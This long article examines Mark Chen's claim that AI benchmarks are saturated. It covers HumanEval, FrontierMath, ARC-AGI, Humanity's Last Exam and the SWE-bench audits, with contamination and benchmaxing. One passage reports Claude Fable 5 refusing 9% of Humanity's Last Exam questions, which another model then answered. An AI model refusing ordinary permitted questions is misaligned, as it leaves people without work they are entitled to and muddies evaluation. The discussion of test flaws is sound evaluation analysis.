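# Mark Chen on saturated benchmarks and how to measure AI progress

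## What does Mark Chen mean when he says the benchmarks are used up?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, means that the best AI models now score so high on the standard tests that people learn little from another good result. He has made this argument at launch events and in interviews since December 2024.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. An "eval", short for evaluation, is any test of a model, including benchmarks, contests and trials in real use. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them.

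Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) make the last definition exact in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when chance could explain the differences between the top models' scores and those scores are also close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores cluster well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation, because later models may score clearly higher. Models can match human performance on a benchmark without saturating it, because two models can both beat people and still differ measurably from each other.

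### HumanEval, from 0% to trivial

Chen helped to make a benchmark that has since gone through the whole cycle. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. Chen is listed first on the paper and shares equal credit with five other authors. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The team ran the programs instead of comparing their text with a reference solution because many different programs do the same job, and wrong programs often looked more like the reference solution than right ones did. They wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site,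 which already contained solutions to existing puzzles.

The scoring rule, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore made a larger number of attempts, n (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and computed for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes five attempts and two of them pass. There are ten ways to pick two attempts out of five, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. For a single attempt the formula gives 2/5, or 0.4. Calculating pass@2 as if each attempt had an independent 40% chance of passing would give 1 − 0.6², or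 0.64, and this method underestimates on average. The benchmark score is the mean over all 164 problems.

Codex, the code-writing model in the paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. GPT-3, the general language model from which OpenAI developed it, solved none, and GPT-J, an open model, solved 11.4%. The problems also varied widely in difficulty. Codex had a 90% chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, a 17% chance of summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance of undoing a simple scrambling of letters. Results this spread out made it easy to rank models and left plenty of room for improvement.

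By 2024 HumanEval was the most widely used test of its kind and the de facto standard, according to *The Cost of AI-Assisted Coding* (2024). Akhtar and colleagues give it as an example of a saturated benchmark, one on which the leading systems get almost the same score. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, planned to drop some saturated benchmarks from its index of model ability, and the podcast notes on ivy.fm's *Podcasts about latent* describe coding tasks in HumanEval's style as "now trivial for small models". Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark was valid to begin with, saturation means that the models have solved the task. HumanEval is still good evidence that models can write a short function from a description, but it can't rank the models that have solved that task.

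### How little a nearly full score can show

Chen made his first well-known remark about saturation on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). He read out a series of scores, which appear in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine-made transcript of the broadcast. On AIME 2024, a pair of qualifying exams for the US mathematical olympiad, o3 scored 96.7%, or 29 of 30 questions. Chen said the model "often just misses one question".

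The standard error of such a score, the usual measure of how far luck could have moved it, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For o3's 29 out of 30, it is 3.3 percentage points. One question is worth the same amount, so a model with a perfect score would lead o3 by only one standard error. A 95% confidence interval around o3's score (by Wilson's method, which suits scores near the limit) runs from about 83% to 99%. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had scored 83.3%, at about the bottom of that range. o3 was clearly better at mathematics than o1, but a 30-question test could barely show it and could not rank o3 against later models.

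GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, was less saturated. o3 scored 87.7% and o1 scored 78%, while Chen said experts with a PhD score about 70% in their own field. The standard error of o3's score was 2.3 points, and the gap between the two models was about two and a half times its standard error, so the test could still separate them. Chen's wording in the broadcast, that many of the benchmarks were "reaching saturation" or nearing it, allowed for this difference.

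Akhtar and colleagues have tried to measure how common saturation is. For each benchmark, they divide the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the standard error of that gap to get R. They then compute a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores get closer together. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

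That figure depends, however, on the index using the square root of the number of questions, which keeps huge test sets from dominating the results. For a 164-question test on which the top five models score between 93% and 96%, the index is 0.89 with the square root, close to the highest class, but 0.24 with the full number of questions, which counts as low. Making the same switch across the whole sample hardly changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same class. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which every model is stuck can be classed as saturated. The survey is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that half of them are saturated.

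### From harder tests to an "evals crisis"

In December 2024, Chen said the past year had shown the need for "really harder benchmarks" and recommended FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished research-level mathematics problems.

The complaint was broader nine months later in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), a joint interview with Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published by the investment firm a16z on 25 September. The transcript puts both men's answers under Chen's name, so its statements are attributed here to both. They said that the evals of the last few years were close to saturated, that moving from 96% to 98% was not the most important thing in the world, and that the field had "a little bit of a deficit of great evaluations". They still found mathematics and programming contests exciting, but said these were nearing saturation too.

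Chen went further on 4 March 2026, in a public conversation with the mathematician Terence Tao at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. By then, OpenAI's models had reached gold-medal level in high-school mathematics and programming competitions. Chen said that "we've just kind of run out of these human written benchmarks", and later that "we are out of good evals" and scientific research was now taking their place (*Terence Tao and Mark Chen*, 2026). By June, in an interview for the podcast Latent Space, he was saying that the field was "in an evals crisis" (*OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, 2026). He explained that there are few benchmarks that everybody accepts as a gold standard, and that the great ones, which people know the way they know the SAT from school, are all fully saturated.

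The most sensible reading of Chen's March statement is that the field has run short of public tests that are hard enough to rank the leading models and familiar enough for outsiders to trust the ranking. He does not seem to believe the literal reading, that nobody can write a good test any more. In the June interview he also said that AI coding tools now let one person put together a high-quality eval very quickly, and that OpenAI always invests in new ones. But a company can build a dozen private evals in a month and still lack a public test of this kind.

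### What a high score predicts

In the a16z interview, the speakers also make an argument that would hold even if no benchmark were saturated. In the era of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, they say, developers followed one recipe. They trained a model on a great deal of data, then used evals to see how well it generalized to different tasks. Developers hadn't targeted a particular subject, so a good result in one subject was a fair sign of strength in others.

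Reinforcement learning has weakened that link. A model attempts problems repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. A developer can use this to make the model an expert in a chosen domain, which raises its score there but may not improve it in any other domain. According to *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, the model can be extremely good on some evals without this indicating "as great generalization to other things".

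Imagine two models that both get 90% on contest mathematics. One was trained broadly and gets 80% on chemistry problems of a kind it never practised. The other practised mathematics intensively and gets 55% on the same chemistry problems. Both mathematics scores are accurate, but the same score should lead us to expect different chemistry results depending on how the model was trained. A harder mathematics test would not help, since it would only measure mathematical ability more finely. The problem is therefore more fundamental than models getting full marks. It also differs from what Chen calls benchmaxing, which is training on tasks very like a benchmark's own, because the second model really is good at mathematics.

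The two speakers give no measurements in the interview to support the argument, though they run the training in question and have reason to know. Some outside evidence supports it. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, said on its podcast that models have made only halting progress on Epoch's chess puzzles. AI companies presumably care little about chess, but a general reasoner that can solve very hard mathematics ought to manage the puzzles. However, Burnham also finds coding agents useful well beyond the tasks that appear in benchmarks. He says he can't tell whether this is true generalization or whether the companies have quietly trained on far more kinds of task than outsiders see. To find out, he suggests keeping two hidden benchmarks in unrelated fields, such as dull office work and video games, and watching whether the scores rise together. Even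 that could mislead, because a company might happen to buy training material that resembles one of them.

### Is it really a crisis?

Burnham disagrees and calls the present a "golden age of benchmarking", because capable models give benchmarks far more to measure. His main example is GPQA, one of the tests that Chen reported in December 2024. GPQA was built at the end of 2023, with experts checking each other's questions, before anyone outside the laboratories expected reasoning models. Burnham thinks it was properly saturated only in the winter of 2025, two years later and about a year after Chen's remark. He also thinks a benchmark can be worth having even if it is saturated on the day of release, because it gives people a measurement of what had been only an impression. In his view, there is a new benchmark to make as long as someone can spend half a day trying and failing to get a model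 to do a useful task.

Good tests are getting more expensive, though. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski has been building MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. He expected it to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before he could release it. One was a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Adamczewski believes the benefits of testing will grow along with the cost, because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. He is less optimistic than Burnham about what the scores mean. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA's questions correctly, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than the ones that followed. Epoch's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that good tests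 have run out, but a much weaker answer to the worry that a high score predicts little beyond the test.

A newer test shows how much results depend on the scoring rule. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, which makes the benchmark look like another saturated one. When models had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%.

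Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, gets four in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. But the stricter rule also widens the gap between the leaders from two points on single tries to twelve, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. With 136 families, twelve points is nearly three standard errors. Faisal's (2026) *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. HumanEval's pass@k, by contrast, gives credit for one success in k tries, so models reach the maximum score sooner. Under that rule, with four tries, all five leaders get 100% on Humanity's First Exam too.

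Kelly and colleagues built the exam out of known weak spots, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often models get easy questions wrong in daily use. Questions with pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on those than on text.

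Other visual tests leave far more room for improvement. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested the visual perception of models including GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave 24 models 522 tasks of intuitive visual reasoning. It sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause, which means at least two-thirds of first attempts failed. Misperception caused 53% of the failures, wrong guesses about things outside the picture 41%, and faulty logic only 5%.

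Eight months after Chen said that the human-written benchmarks had run out, researchers were still publishing tests that the best models could not saturate. His claim holds up much better for written problems in mathematics, science and coding, the source of nearly all his examples. In the June interview he said that reinforcement learning works best in fields with a clear right answer, such as mathematics and computer science, and that vision comes more naturally to people than to models. The first point can't fully explain the gap, because the question of how many mugs have no steam also has a clear right answer.

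## How have the harder tests he pointed to held up?

FrontierMath, the mathematics test that Chen recommended at a launch in December 2024, remained difficult for less than two years. OpenAI also presented a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI at that launch. ARC-AGI is now in its third version, and the best models score above 90% on all three, though on the third only with the right settings. On Humanity's Last Exam, which OpenAI cited at another launch in February 2025, the best models were still far from full marks in August 2026. Part of that gap probably comes from mistakes in the answer key.

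### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems by professional mathematicians, nearly all of them unpublished. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer. The answer is often a whole number or a formula, and a computer marks it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight human teams between them answered about 35% of the questions correctly. Epoch thinks 20–30% is a fairer estimate of human performance in that contest.

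At the o3 launch, Chen called this the toughest mathematical benchmark available and said every existing model scored below 2%. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes him as saying o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, so OpenAI had let o3 use an unusually large amount on each problem.

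OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained the arrangement after a public dispute in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to both the problems and their solutions. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not get it until the o3 launch approached. Epoch then disclosed the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or could read them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had written problems, and many had not known these details. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

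Epoch was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It was still finishing them when it published the clarification, so nobody could have used them to check the score Chen announced.

When Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it got about 10%. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). Luck is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error on sets of those sizes. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one it showed in December and had less compute available. Both figures can therefore be right, but only Epoch's describes a model that customers could use.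 The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

Access to the answers seems unlikely to have helped OpenAI's later models much, unless Epoch AI happened to hold back the easier problems. By 2026 OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4 it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 problems held out in Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap there could be wrong by about 15 points in either direction. The Tier 4 result is more reassuring, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems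 OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't.

The answer key turned out to be a bigger problem. In May 2026 Epoch said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* dates to 12 June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12 others, together 42% of the original 350. These included 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If the old version gave no credit for correct solutions to those 19, then GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4 amounted to roughly 60% of the sound problems. Errors in the test were therefore probably responsible for some of the models' apparent failures.

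Scores on the corrected version were much higher from the start. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, up from a record of 19% at the start of the year, and called the test saturated. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so the model missed one.

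### ARC-AGI

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first into the second and apply it to a new grid. Greg Kamradt, president of the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Chen a puzzle during the o3 broadcast. Chen saw that he had to count the coloured cells in each yellow square and draw a border of that width. Kamradt said that no AI had yet solved that puzzle. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old solutions should not help much. The foundation also keeps a "semi-private" set of 100 unpublished puzzles for testing models.

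On that set o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 1,024 attempts and 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, just above the foundation's 85% threshold for human performance. Each doubling of compute added about 1.6 points. The foundation later estimated that the first run cost $26 a puzzle and the second $4,560, about 900 times the roughly $5 it would cost to have a person solve one.

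OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for people to train on, so OpenAI broke no rule, but the training makes it harder to attribute the score purely to o3's ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. On stage, one OpenAI presenter called ARC-AGI a benchmark "that we've been targeting", and another corrected this, apparently to say that they admired the test but had done nothing specific for it. Coconote's transcript is garbled here and doesn't label the speakers, so it is unclear whether Chen made either remark.

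The released version of o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That 82% probably overstates its ability, since the unanswered puzzles tended to be harder. Counting them as wrong would lower the score to 30%. ARC Prize left the high-setting run off its leaderboard because it produced too few answers.

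ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids, but its puzzles combined several rules and required more abstraction. The released version of o3 scored below 3% on it. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% on both versions of the test at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grids with 135 small interactive games, split into public, semi-private and fully private sets, as *Gap between human frontier models* describes. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

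OpenAI blamed its models' low scores on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

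ARC Prize used a plain, standard harness to give every company's model the same conditions. It now reports two scores. On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. Depending on the reasoning setting, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% with OpenAI's features.

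The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the other is better evidence of what Astra can do, because customers can use the same memory features. In that setup, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Still, a good enough harness can make it hard to tell how much the model contributed to the result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system by three outside developers that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026 for $2,986. In that system, the model can hand over part of the work to a separate builder, which writes a working simulation of the game that the model uses to plan. However, anyone can study the public games in advance, so that result is weaker evidence than a score on hidden ones.

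### Humanity's Last Exam

Long Phan, Alice Gatti and colleagues introduced this test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). It has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects, some with pictures, and each has a definite answer that is hard to find by searching the internet. The team tried each candidate question on the leading models of the day and rejected it if the models answered correctly, which partly explains the low scores at the start. The team published the questions but kept a private test set to check whether a model had merely learned the public ones.

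In February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* reported a record 26.6% for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Chen was one of the presenters in the announcement video, as *Agents Go Deep* notes, but the figure comes from the company's written announcement.

The best score had roughly doubled by August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* put Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, ahead of two settings of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9% and 54.4%. The firm uses only the 2,158 questions without pictures, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The test could therefore barely separate the leaders, even though they were far from full marks. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation if the next few models were as close. The comparison with deep research is rough, because that system could browse the web and was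 tested on a version of the exam with more than 3,000 questions.

Web access can make a large difference to scores. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's test report. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for signs of looked-up answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Without such checks, a higher score could just mean that the model had looked up the answers.

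Fable 5's first place also depended on another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and that Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the refused questions, it added about four points to Fable 5's score, more than enough to determine which model came first.

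The best models may also be closer to the exam's highest achievable score than their results suggest. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly loses the point, so even a model that got every question right would score below 100%.

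### How long a hard test lasts

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months if one accepts the score with OpenAI's memory features. FrontierMath's original Tier 4 set lasted about fourteen months, counting from July 2025, the date given in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). These results mostly fit what the host, Anson Ho, says in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, that most benchmarks saturate within months and really good ones last perhaps a year or two.

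A very low first score did not guarantee that a test would stay hard for long. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1% to 99.9% within months, while Humanity's Last Exam started with much higher scores and had more room for improvement in August 2026. Epoch's Greg Burnham argued in May 2026 that the old kind of reasoning test was finished. His view, as given in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, is that new tests must give up at least one of four features: using only text, setting short tasks, being easy to grade, and asking questions that human experts still answer better than AI.

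In January, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set that began with 14 problems no human had solved but whose solutions a computer could check. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular pattern of symmetries, which is quick to check but very hard to find. The contributing mathematicians guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would have to work on it full-time for an even chance of success. Their guesses ranged from one to four weeks for some problems to three to ten years for others. Epoch removes solved problems from the set, so there is no percentage score to saturate, but also no score for ranking models.

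By July the collection had grown to 50 problems, and AI has since helped solve some of them. Epoch AI had to drop two because its checking programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. This time Epoch owns the problems itself and will sell access to the checking programs to anyone, though OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test that does give a score. It uses 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and allows each model $300 of compute and 72 hours per problem. The model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This can add a lot of work. For example, an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

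Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets, varied its setup and let it try many problems again. Astra solved three more, and every successful attempt at those three cost more than the original $300 limit. The extra runs brought its total to five problems, or 7%, but raised the compute bill from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000.

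## How can a good score mislead, and what does he do about it?

A model can score well because its training data contained the answers, or because its developers trained it heavily on very similar questions. Either way, the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. To guard against this, Chen uses many evals, keeps replacing them, works with outsiders, separates the people who write evals from those who train models, and watches how models perform in real use. These measures help, but in 2026 OpenAI still had to abandon two coding benchmarks, the second less than five months after recommending it.

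### Contamination and benchmaxing

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers are in the training data. Benchmaxing, which Chen discussed in *OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, requires only that the training data include questions very similar to the test's.

The usual defence against contamination is to search the training data for copies of the test and delete them. Benchmark authors can help by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes their files easy to find. But in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins explained that this fails for tasks that come from GitHub, because the original project contains the same bug report and fix without the canary string.

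Even a perfect search for copies would not stop benchmaxing. One coding task, for example, is to fix a bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, that made it query its database for a user even when it had no username to look up. A developer could delete every copy of that bug report and its fix, then train a model on ten thousand new reports of the same length, about similar Python projects, with the same kind of tests. The search would find no match because none of the text is the same. The model would get better at short Python repairs, but perhaps no better at designing a program or working for a week in another language.

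A model learns to fix bugs by practicing on them, so good training and benchmaxing differ in degree. Benchmaxing shows up as a benchmark score that rises much faster than performance on other tasks in the same field. Contamination is easier to prove because a contaminated model can sometimes recite the answer.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen are then run. One checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works. A Princeton laboratory created the original SWE-bench in 2023. OpenAI hired nearly 100 software engineers to remove unfair tasks, and three of them reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. It published the Verified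 set in August 2024.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it advised other developers to do the same. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

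In 49 of the 82, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests looked for a function called get_annotation, a name not given in the task description, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description left out. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description mentioned only one.

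OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362. Still, the 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

Some models could pass flawed tests because they already knew the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows it recalling that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in six months. Two equally skilled models could therefore score several points apart if only one had seen the original fixes.

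To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not given too much away. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the description. The results are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published selected examples rather than a count, so the results don't show how many points each model gained. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

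### The recommended replacement

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale. Watkins said that about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an expert less than an hour, while Pro has longer tasks, more projects and several programming languages. OpenAI also found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This evidence reasonably supported the claim that Pro was harder and less contaminated, but it did not show that Pro's tests were fair.

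The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random Pro tasks. The most common problem was that tests barely checked the required feature. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. In another, the tests had been copied from before a bug was fixed, so a correct solution would fail. A commenter who later audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

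OpenAI eventually reached a similar conclusion. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation, on 8 July according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. By the time OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

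That score is itself a warning sign. It amounts to about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. In the same review, only about 30 tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete solution. At least 26 of the passes on broken tasks must have another explanation, such as a lucky guess about what the tests required or a memory of the original code.

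OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, rather than naming another replacement. Chen's team had made HumanEval this way in 2021.

### How well his safeguards work

In the June interview Chen said developers need "representative mixtures of evals". A mix makes benchmaxing easier to spot, because tuning a model for one test should raise its score on that test more than on the others. But the tests have to be made in different ways. Both SWE-bench versions reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix, so averaging a model's scores on the two would include the same kind of error twice.

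Chen also described a philosophy that an eval is "already not a good eval" once it is public. That is too strong if taken literally. Glaese said SWE-bench Verified was very valuable at first, and that a benchmark becomes useful when it measures something important and models get perhaps 20% of it right. Constantly replacing benchmarks limits the time for answers to leak into training data, but it breaks the comparison with older models, and a new test may contain undiscovered errors. It also does little against benchmaxing if the new tasks look like the old ones.

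In *Terence Tao and Mark Chen*, Chen suggested a different way to keep answers out of training. A developer could train a model only on what people knew up to a certain date, then give it research problems that people solved later. The answers would be available for marking but could not be in the training data if the developer dated all of it correctly. Chen called this a thought experiment, and it would require training a separate model.

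Another of Chen's safeguards is to work with outside organizations, which reduces the temptation to write a flattering test. This safeguard is weaker when the company pays for the test and holds the answers, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Outside authors also make mistakes, as both SWE-bench versions show. The LessWrong audit was possible because anyone could read SWE-bench Pro's tasks and tests, but publishing them also makes them more likely to end up in training data. A secret test is better protected against contamination, but fewer people can check it for errors. A partial solution is to show the secret questions to independent reviewers but not to any company that trains models.

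Chen's most interesting safeguard is to have separate teams write evals and improve models. He describes this as an adversarial process, in which the evals team tries to make tests that are hard for the model. But Chen also says that much of his and Pachocki's work involves steering the evals, and the two jointly manage the research, so the same leaders influence both what OpenAI trains its models to do and how it measures success. The separation is also incomplete at lower levels. By February 2026, Glaese was leading both the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the human data team, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified.

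None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI has manipulated a result, and the company published evidence of contamination in its own model. But it stopped using each coding benchmark only when the best scores were around 80% and further gains would have meant little. A better test of the evals team's independence would be whether it can publish problems with a benchmark on which OpenAI has just taken a large lead.

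Even a fully independent team could go wrong by making difficulty its goal, because a question can be hard simply because its answer key is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions are faulty, and that a model fails all of these and 20% of the 950 sound ones. If the team keeps only the questions the model failed, it will have 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 21%. Humanity's Last Exam, which rejected questions that leading models could answer, is exposed to the same problem.

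Watching models in use avoids some of these difficulties, since customers bring new tasks that nobody wrote as a test. Chen says it gives OpenAI a sense of how long a task its models can handle in mathematics and software. But these tasks usually have no answer key, and customers may avoid tasks they expect the model to fail. OpenAI also learns much of this only after release, and outsiders can't check most of it. In the March conversation, Chen said OpenAI uses its work with scientists to find where its models "fall over" and then fix those weaknesses. This is sensible, but once OpenAI has trained on a weakness, success on similar tasks is no longer independent evidence of general ability.

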